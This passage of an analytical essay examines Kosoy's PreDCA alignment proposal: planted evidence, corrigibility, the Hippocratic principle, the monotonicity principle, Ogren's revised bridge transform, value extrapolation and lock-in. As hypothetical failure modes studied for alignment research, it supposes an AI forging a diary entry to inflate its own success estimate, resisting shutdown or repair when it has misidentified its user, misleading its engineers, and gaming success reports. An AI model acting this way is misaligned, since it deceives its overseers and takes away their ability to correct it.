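| Burns it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Forges an entry | 0.4 | 1 |

An AI that maximised its own later estimate would forge the diary entry. PreDCA's AI chooses its whole policy in advance using its prior, so it compares the plans by the middle column and chooses to read the diary. It also has no reason to burn the diary, even if it plans for the worst case, because a policy can always ignore what the diary says.

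The calculation assumes that Alice's values don't depend on the AI's policy. This assumption may fail in the Newcomb-like hypotheses that Kosoy uses to detect precursors, in which people predict what the AI would do and decide on that basis whether to start it. Suppose Alice is hard to please and Bob is easy to please, and each would start only an AI that they expected to like. If the user is whoever starts the AI, the AI's policy helps determine who its user is, and the AI might prefer a policy that appeals to Bob. Neither version of PreDCA specifies the user in such a hypothesis.

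The argument also concerns PreDCA's specification, which an imperfect approximation might not follow. If engineers trained a system to raise its own later estimates of success, it could learn to forge diaries after all.

### Outsiders who plant evidence

Outsiders have a motive to mislead the AI. For example, a furniture company that wants the AI to buy its desks might plant a thousand forged emails in which Alice praises them. Soto called such attacks very basic and expected the AI to see through them. Invented numbers can illustrate his argument about interlocking traces.

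Suppose the hypothesis that somebody forged the emails takes 30 extra bits to describe, and each independent record that conflicts with the emails, such as a receipt for a rival's desk or a colleague's memory of her complaints, takes 5 bits to explain away if the emails are genuine. With six such records, the two hypotheses are equally likely. With ten, forgery is favored by 20 bits, or about a million to one. Planting more emails hardly helps the company, because a single forger could have written them all.

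The defence is weaker if the company controls most of the records the AI can see, for example because it runs the AI's only connection to the outside world. The AI might also do something irreversible before it finds the receipts. The cut-off doesn't help, because the forged emails are evidence about the period before the cut-off.

### Influence before the start

The company could avoid the risks of forgery by persuading Alice to love its desks before the launch. All the evidence about her would then be genuine, and the AI would correctly infer that she wanted the desks. An earlier AI that Alice had talked to every day for years could shape her values much more deeply. The first version of PreDCA ignored the earlier AI's goals, but that wouldn't undo its effects on Alice. The cut-off protects her only from the AI that is about to start, and neither version takes into account how she acquired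 her values.

How much this influence matters depends on when Alice's program begins, which Kosoy doesn't specify. If the user is an instant-agent, her program includes her memories and the results of any earlier persuasion. If the program begins at her birth, everything that has happened to her is input. Her policy then includes what she would have done if she had never met the company's salesman, and the persuasion hasn't changed the program.

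A policy that starts at Alice's birth also includes what she would have done after every other possible upbringing. A single utility function that explains all that behavior might contain only what she would want after any upbringing, such as food and company, and leave out her daughter and her piano. Starting somewhere in between would require a reason for choosing that moment, and perhaps a way of telling manipulation from education. These difficulties are inferences from the definitions, and the published discussions of PreDCA don't seem to raise them.

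### An AI that does not accept correction

Fixing the target in the past prevents manipulators from changing it, but also prevents Alice from correcting it once the AI is confident. Kosoy warned about this "incorrigibility."

While the AI is unsure what Alice wants, it has a good reason to ask her. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if the AI has understood her correctly and −10 if it hasn't. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05, but lets the AI drop a bad plan and get 0 instead of −10. Asking is better whenever the probability of a misunderstanding is above 0.5 per cent. Below that, the AI goes ahead without asking, whether or not its confidence is justified.

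If the AI has identified the wrong person as the user, protests may hardly affect its confidence. Suppose the AI gives odds of 99 to 1 that Bob is the user rather than Alice, and Alice objects to its actions. She would certainly object if she were the user, but she would also object with probability 0.95 if Bob were, because an AI working for him would annoy her. Her protest therefore lowers the odds only to about 94 to 1. If she then reaches for the power switch, the AI will let her use it only if that serves what it takes to be Bob's values. The mistake could last as long as the AI does, and a more capable AI would do more damage.

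Kosoy's first reply is that "corrigibility" has no definite meaning until designers specify which part of the system they assume is free of errors. Designers want an AI that accepts modifications because their first attempt may contain errors. But an error that ruins the AI's goals could just as well ruin its willingness to accept modifications, so they have to assume that some part has no errors. A reader answered that the people most interested in corrigibility expect to get a few simple properties right before they know what they want from alignment. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption when he told Kosoy that training an AI to follow Coherent Extrapolated Volition would be much harder than training it to be corrigible.

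More recent work challenges Kosoy's view that corrigibility is especially hard to formalise. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers for the AAAI 2026 conference. The second formalises a notion of corrigibility from 2015 and claims the first rigorous guarantees for it, with limits on the probability of failure when the AI learns or plans imperfectly. These guarantees wouldn't automatically apply to PreDCA, because its AI accepts correction only when the inferred utility function favours it.

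Kosoy also wanted people to think more about how to build tools for inspecting a PreDCA AI's reasoning. The tools would have to show whether the AI has identified Alice or Bob as the user. Engineers would need to check this before the AI could act on its conclusion, since an AI working for Bob might have a reason to mislead them or resist repair.

### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy suggested combining PreDCA with an idea that she had proposed earlier, the Hippocratic principle. It requires that the AI not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, in expectation by the user's beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions it as a weak version of corrigibility that might be feasible. In simplified notation, her formal condition is

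E[(V_user − V_AI)⁺] ≤ ε

Here V_user is the expected value, from the user's point of view, if the user carries on alone in a given universe, and V_AI is the expected value if the AI acts. The superscript plus replaces negative numbers with 0, E averages over the universes that the AI considers possible, and ε is a small tolerance.

The plus counts gains as zero, so gains in one universe can't make up for losses in another. Suppose there are two equally likely universes, and Alice alone would achieve 0.5 in each. A plan that achieves 0.9 in the first and 0.4 in the second is better on average, but it falls short by 0.1 in the second universe. The average shortfall is 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.01 forbids the plan.

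Kosoy argued that a Hippocratic AI wouldn't resist a beneficial modification, because it may resist only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless. Her argument assumes that the AI has reliable, though possibly incomplete, information about the user's policy and preferences.

In her example of such an AI, the user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed at a task. The AI looks for short courses of action that the user might have taken anyway and that lead to better reports. The danger is that some actions improve only the report. If Alice has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking such an action herself in the next hour, and the AI chooses from the most promising tenth of what she might do, the chance rises to at most 1 per cent. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* noted that the scheme still needs humans whose estimates of success are well calibrated.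 The reports are also the kind of feedback channel that PreDCA was meant to avoid.

PreDCA could apply the condition to inferred values instead of reports, but then "the user" in the condition would be whoever the AI has identified. An AI that was certain Bob was the user would take care not to harm Bob. If it still had doubts, the condition might protect Alice as well, because the average covers every hypothesis the AI has kept. Suppose Alice would be 0.4 worse off if the AI worked for Bob than if she managed alone. If the AI gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that she is the user, her shortfall contributes 0.02 to the average, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, so the AI must reject the plan. At a weight of 0.02, the contribution is only 0.008, and the AI may go ahead. If the AI has discarded the true hypothesis, that Alice is the user, because it found a second agent in the room,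 her loss doesn't count.

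## Whether the inferred values are the ones the user holds

The AI can only attribute to the user a utility function that its theory allows. In Kosoy and Appel's original theory, no allowed utility function could rate suffering as worse than nothing at all, though most people think it is.

### More programs are never worse

The monotonicity principle requires that utility never fall when the universe runs more programs. To explain it to a reader, Kosoy used the example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The universe may run the agent's program on one of these inputs, on both or on neither. The agent may prefer red to green, but "neither" must be its worst outcome and "both" its best.

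For such an agent, death is the worst thing that can happen, and an extra copy of itself never does any harm. For an agent that cares about everyone, the worst possible outcome is the destruction of the universe, and adding a separate world can't make things worse, no matter what happens in it.

Suppose Alice values a happy life at 10, a life of constant pain at −10, and the absence of either at 0. The principle forbids this function because running the program of a person in constant pain would lower utility. Moving the zero point doesn't change that. If we add 10 to every value, the painful life is worth 0 and its absence 10. Under the principle, Alice can prefer the happy life to the painful one when only one of them can happen, but she can't prefer that nobody live the painful one. If she refused to bring such a person into existence, the AI would have to interpret this as a mistake or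 as a sign that she wanted something else.

### Why the original definitions require it

In the lamp example, the AI couldn't be certain that an unrelated program wasn't running, and the same is true of every program. The smaller the set α of assignments that the physical facts leave open, the more programs run. If the bridge transform allows some α, it also allows every smaller α that still contains the true assignment, because shrinking α only makes the transform's deleting step remove more weight, and a belief that contains a contribution also contains every lighter one.

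The AI can therefore never exclude the possibility that the universe runs every program, including those of people in pain. It also judges each plan by the worst case. With Alice's values, this gives:

| Lives that the physical facts settle | Alice's value | Worst case, if other lives may also be running |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −10 |
| Happy life only | 10 | 0 |
| Painful life only | −10 | −10 |
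| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the happy life still adds 10, but creating the painful life makes no difference because the AI's worst case already includes it. Even an AI that started with Alice's own values would act as if its utility function obeyed the principle.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critical article, reaches the same conclusion without the bridge transform. Its argument needs only worst-case reasoning and the assumption that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than their number. Suppose an agent is offered an ice cream for a child in return for creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, so it assumes the worst, that they are full of tiny copies of this same victim. If the badness of n copies is 1,000 × √n and there are already 10¹²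 of them, one more adds only 0.0005. The worst case contains no hidden ice creams, since those would be good, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value of 1 and the agent accepts.

An ordinary Bayesian would have no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams. The article concludes that the asymmetry is a serious weakness of infra-Bayesianism in general, not only of the physicalist version. A reply to the article, apparently by Kosoy, says that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory makes this assumption because hypotheses then behave well mathematically when the AI moves to a finer description of physics. The reply conjectures that this good behaviour is important for learning, but says nobody knows whether the assumption is necessary.

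### The answers Kosoy considered

When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy said that she didn't know. She then listed six possibilities, roughly from the boring to the weird:

1. The theory is wrong.
2. The theory is incomplete, and some extension removes the principle. The obvious extensions looked uglier to her, and she couldn't tell whether they would break anything important.
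3. Humans aren't physicalist agents, even if the theory is useful for building AI.
4. Humans aren't physicalist agents, but with enough thought they would come to believe in a simulator or deity who is one, and they would be right to by their own standards.
5. The universe can run only so many programs, so running a worthless one uses up room for a valuable one.
6. People are confused when they think that hell is worse than death. Perhaps only a person's best-off future copy matters, and there is always a "dead copy" to take that role.

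The third and fourth answers would be awkward for PreDCA, because the AI has to model its user with the same theory. The fifth needs no change to the theory, and Kosoy has sometimes argued from it that an AI which obeys the principle might not create much suffering. But this argument works only where suffering competes with happiness for the same resources. Suppose one plan produces 60 happy lives and, as a by-product, 40 painful ones, while another produces 55 happy lives and no painful ones. An AI that values painful lives at 0 picks the first plan, because it values that plan at 600 and the second at 550. By Alice's values, the first plan is worth only 200 and the second is still worth 550.

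One reader was more sympathetic to the sixth answer. In what the reader called a hand-wavy idea, evolution may have given people such a strong drive to avoid suffering that it can turn into a wish not to exist, which they would give up on full reflection. A commenter on the quark argument wanted to change the worst-case rule instead, so that the agent expects things to drift towards the state that random disturbance would produce. That state is bad for most places but an improvement on a hell. For example, random shelling makes a city worse, but it makes a minefield safer by setting off some of the mines. The commenter didn't know what this change would do to the theory's proofs.

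About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called the conflict between the principle and human preferences "the strongest objection to this formalism". Every solution she knew still involved "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Soto thought an ad hoc fix wouldn't be enough and the theory needed a breakthrough. He thought the same about the problem of programs that count as running though nobody executes them.

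### Ogren's revision

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, follows the second answer on Kosoy's list. Ogren credits her with all of the mathematics.

The article first defines what the AI may believe about running programs. Such a belief, called a "computationalist hypothesis", is a set Θ of contributions over pairs (y, α), where the assignment y must again be a member of α. The new condition is that if Θ allows a pair (y, α), it also allows every pair formed by replacing y with another member of α. In symbols, χ(s × id)∗Θ ⊆ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ.

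This means the AI can't be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs that program. For example, it can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 in a universe where nothing depends on the answer.

Ogren then calls the old bridge transform "liberal" and defines a "conservative" one, which works in three steps:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the contributions whose sets α cannot be any larger. On these, the universe runs as little as the physical facts allow.
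3. Add whatever the replacements of y produce from these contributions, together with all mixtures and all lighter contributions.

In the lamp example, the conservative transform drops {10} and keeps only {10, 11}. This leaves the unrelated program's output open, so the AI concludes that the program isn't running. The transform removes the principle as well as the extra possibilities. In the table of happy and painful lives, the AI would now use Alice's own values, and a painful life would lower utility by 10. The revision doesn't help with Soto's programs that nobody executes, because the link between the two outputs had already reduced α to {10} in that case.

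Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those on which particular programs don't run, and that it leaves such a hypothesis unchanged. Another result is useful for finding the user. If whether program 1 runs depends on program 2's output under a hypothesis, then the universe must at least partly run program 2. So if the AI runs exactly when Alice's program returns "press Enter", the universe must at least partly run her program.

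The revision has a drawback, which Ogren describes in a footnote. For example, a world might have only one possible physical state, and a program might return either 1 or 2. An AI that knows nothing about how the world and the program are related should leave open whether the program runs. It does so with the liberal transform, but with the conservative transform it is confident that physics has no connection with the program. If it then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the program runs. Learning something should only remove possibilities, but here it adds one that the AI had ruled out.

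An AI using the old transform could never be sure that nobody was suffering inside quarks, but one using the new transform may be sure simply because it has no information about quarks. The same overconfidence could affect the rule that a hypothesis must contain exactly one user. The AI can now conclude that there is no second agent beside the keyboard, but it may do so too easily from a coarse description of the room.

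The revision also gives the AI a reason to avoid "mindcrime", harming people by simulating them. The AI often doesn't need a detailed simulation to predict how somebody will react. For example, it can infer that a person who hates getting wet won't enjoy a thunderstorm. But PreDCA infers Alice's values from everything she would do, including in terrible situations, and some of those predictions may need a more detailed simulation. Ogren notes that an aversion to mindcrime could interfere with learning, and suggests that the AI might have to ignore the problem on a single trusted computer.

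According to Ogren, the biggest gap is now the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents. Such a theory would define their regret, roughly how much worse an agent does than it could have done, and prove limits on it. Ogren considers these limits critical to proving an agent safe. He would also like a list of natural properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, which might confirm the conservative transform or lead to a better one.

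Soto's prediction was only partly right. Kosoy removed the principle but kept the framework by changing a single step. However, the new transform lacks a property the old one had, and without Ogren's list nobody can tell whether it is more than a well-behaved patch.

### Happiness and happiness on reflection

Even if the theory can express what Alice values, the AI may prefer a simpler function that fits her ordinary behaviour equally well. A reader of one exposition of PreDCA raised this problem by comparing two kinds of happiness. The first is happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The second is the happiness that people would value if they were much wiser, which wouldn't include putting everyone's brain in a vat and keeping it content with drugs. The second is probably harder to describe. People's behaviour promotes both about equally in ordinary life, where nobody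 has a vat to offer, so the AI would give more weight to the first.

Suppose U takes 200 bits to describe and E(U) takes 260, and that Alice's agency measure g is 500 for both. The scores, g − K(U) and g − K(E(U)), are then 300 and 240. The AI would give brain chemistry about 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, times as much weight as happiness on reflection, and it might start building vats.

Alice's policy also covers situations that never come up, and her choices in them may distinguish the two goals. Suppose the policy includes 80 separate occasions when somebody offers her a shortcut to pleasant brain chemistry, and she refuses every time. A policy that accepted or refused at random would refuse all 80 offers with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, so the refusals could raise her g for E(U) by up to 80 bits. They add nothing to her g for U, because they are mistakes if U is her goal.

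But the 80-bit figure for the refusals comes from a uniform prior over policies, which Kosoy can't use because of the copy function. Under a simplicity prior, the refusals add little more than the length, in bits, of a rule that produces them. "Refuse every such offer" might take 20 bits.

| | Brain chemistry, U | Happiness on reflection, E(U) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour only | 300 | 240 |
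| With 80 refusals, uniform prior | At most 300 | 320 |
| With 80 refusals, 20-bit rule | At most 300 | 260 |

Alice would have to refuse the vat in a way that is hard to reproduce without sharing her values, perhaps because her refusals depend on the details of each offer.

Kosoy doesn't seem to have answered this objection, but her definitions suggest two replies. The first is that in her theory a utility function refers to programs and their outputs, not to chemicals, so the function U would have to be translated into those terms, which might make it longer. U could avoid this, though, by referring to the output of the part of Alice's brain that registers pleasure. A better reply is that Alice's policy includes what she would say after a year of thinking about vats, so the AI doesn't lack information about her reflective views. But the formula gives those answers no special authority and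 counts them as a few more of her actions, alongside everything she does without thinking.

PreDCA includes part of what Coherent Extrapolated Volition was meant to provide. If Alice takes a useless medicine because she wants to recover, the AI can combine her wish with better knowledge and find a medicine that works. The objection applies to cases where knowing more and thinking longer would change what she wants.

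### Mistakes that follow a rule

Because Alice makes mistakes, several utility functions may fit her about equally well. Kosoy suggests choosing between them either arbitrarily or by a risk-averse rule, and the two methods can lead to different results.

Suppose Alice saves little for her old age. She may value the present more, or she may value both equally and lack self-control. The AI can spend her money on her now, save it, or do some of each:

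| Plan | Value if she prefers the present | Value if she lacks self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Save | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Do some of each | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An arbitrary choice between the explanations could leave her with only 0.2 or 0.3. A risk-averse AI would choose the mixed plan, which gives her 0.7 either way. But multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't change the behaviour it explains, so her policy doesn't determine the scale of the last column relative to the middle one. If the AI multiplied the last column by 0.4, the worst case would be 0.28 for the mixed plan and 0.3 for saving everything, so it would save everything. A risk-averse rule therefore needs a common scale for the candidates. It also needs a limit on which candidates count, or one absurd utility function could block every useful plan.

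The AI may also be confident but wrong. Soto worried that people's biases are so numerous and systematic that even a very good theory couldn't separate what everyone wants from the quirks of a civilisation. If the AI mistook those quirks for values, the results could be awful. He had earlier argued that the preference for simple utility functions would filter out people's irrationalities. A calculation with Alice's lunches suggests that each view is right about a different kind of mistake.

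Suppose Alice still wants to eat vegetarian food, but now chooses 100 lunches from the same kind of four-dish menu, and the prior over policies is uniform. In one case, she lapses on five scattered days. In the other, she lapses on all 20 Fridays, because she is tired and takes the first dish on the menu, which is never vegetarian on Fridays.

| Lapses | Goal attributed to Alice | g | K(U) | Score |
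|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five scattered days | Vegetarian food | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| Five scattered days | Vegetarian food, with those five exceptions | 200 | 59 | 141 |
| Every Friday | Vegetarian food | 99 | 15 | 84 |
| Every Friday | Vegetarian food, but the first dish on Fridays | 200 | 27 | 173 |

Listing the scattered lapses takes 34 bits and adds exactly 34 bits to g. The table allows 10 more bits for the utility function to specify that there are exceptions and how many. Describing the lapses therefore takes more bits than it adds to g, so the AI treats them as mistakes. The Friday lapses follow a rule that takes only 12 bits to describe and adds about 100 bits to g, so the AI would conclude that Alice wants the first dish on Fridays and keep serving it to her. A simplicity prior over policies would change these figures, but nobody appears to have worked out whether it would change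 the result.

The AI might be right, since Friday's lunch could be a treat. The best evidence would be how Alice would react if somebody pointed out the pattern, and her policy includes that reaction. But a short rule could probably reproduce the reaction too, so it might not add enough evidence to outweigh the 20 lunches.

Combining the values of many people wouldn't solve the problem. If everyone in the office had a different weakness, the combined utility function would include a little of each, but if they all took the first dish on Fridays, it would include that lapse in full. The civilisational quirks Soto describes are shared in the same way.

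### A simpler proposal that can be tested

In 2022, three researchers in a training programme for alignment theorists adapted PreDCA's way of inferring goals to a more ordinary AI design like EfficientZero, which learns a model of its environment and searches within it for good actions. They proposed that engineers first train the model only to predict observations. An "Agentometer" then uses the model to estimate the human operator's policy, and a "Utiliscope" turns this estimate into probabilities for different utility functions, using Kosoy's formula for weighing g against complexity. The engineers connect the part that chooses actions only when the inferred utility function is good enough.

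They expected the formula to account for irrational behaviour by assigning the operator a lower g rather than by adding strange exceptions to the goal. This is correct for scattered lapses but not for Alice's Fridays. They didn't insist on Kosoy's exact balance between competence and simplicity, and proposed finding the best one by trying the method on simpler agents. They also suggested that the weight should rise with g only up to a point and then fall, since the AI knows that its operator is competent but not perfect.

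The researchers programmed a toy version with very small sets of policies, environments and utility functions. They also listed many difficulties with the full plan:

- Nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify the programs that run inside a neural network's model of the world. The bridge transform solves this only in theory.
- Chess programs, thermometers and evolution may have a higher g than the operator and simpler goals, so the AI needs a very reliable way to recognise the operator.
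- The network may describe the world in concepts unlike ours. A goal that is simple in those concepts may be a weird one for a human to have.
- It is unclear over what period to define the utility function. The lifetime of the universe seems impractical, and a short period can't represent everything people care about.
- Measuring g requires a choice of environments. If the AI uses its current beliefs, it may test policies from a moment when the operator is about to die. If it uses a simplicity prior, it gives most weight to unrealistically simple worlds.
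- The trained parts of the system may develop goals of their own.

The researchers saw two possible results of inferring a utility function from an irrational operator. People may be close enough to maximising some utility function for the AI to find a good approximation of it, or the AI may find a simple function whose best outcomes the operator would reject. They thought the first more likely but considered it an empirical question. Two of them ended the project thinking that goals arising in the trained parts were the main problem, and one came to doubt that systems with this design would reach human-level intelligence at all.

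Some of these problems belong to PreDCA's idea and others to its mathematics. Switching to a neural network brings back the difficulty of finding programs, which Kosoy's theory was built to solve. The doubts about the prior, the environments and human irrationality remain with or without the neural network, and tests on simple agents might help with them. But if the method found a goal that researchers had written into an agent, that wouldn't show it can find a goal nobody has written down.

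### Fixing values at launch

If the AI infers Alice's values correctly, it will keep pursuing the values she had at launch for as long as it runs. A powerful AI could lock in the values that one person or generation held at one moment.

Kosoy replied to Soto that she didn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. If Alice wants future people to decide things for themselves, her utility function includes this wish and the AI will leave room for them. If she doesn't, leaving room would be worse by her own values, and she has no other basis for wanting the AI to do it. Soto agreed, though he thought most effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) wouldn't. Kosoy said most of them were confused about ethics.

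Her reply assumes that the AI detects the wish for openness. Suppose a function that contains only Alice's present opinions takes 300 bits to specify, and one that also allows for later changes of mind takes 330. If both fit Alice's behaviour equally well, the AI gives the first about a billion times as much weight. This is the same problem as in the extrapolation objection. People rarely have to choose between their present values and those they might come to hold, so most of their behaviour is weak evidence of which they would put first.

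Soto thought PreDCA would permanently affect the future even if it preserved people's freedom in most respects. In his view, it points the AI at messy patterns of behaviour, rather than at a small set of well-understood values that would keep people alive, and it treats many uncertain assumptions as true.

Some of these assumptions come from the theory rather than from Alice. For example, the AI's utility function can't count identical copies of a happy life, so if future people concluded that the number of copies matters, the AI could not fully respect their conclusion. The monotonicity principle was another such assumption. If somebody had built PreDCA from the 2021 definitions, the AI would have permanently ignored the badness of suffering, whatever Alice wanted.

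Kosoy addresses this worry in her reply under the quark argument. She says she isn't calling for anyone to build an all-powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that occurred to her. She hopes research will eventually justify enough confidence in some set of assumptions, but says nobody is close to that now.
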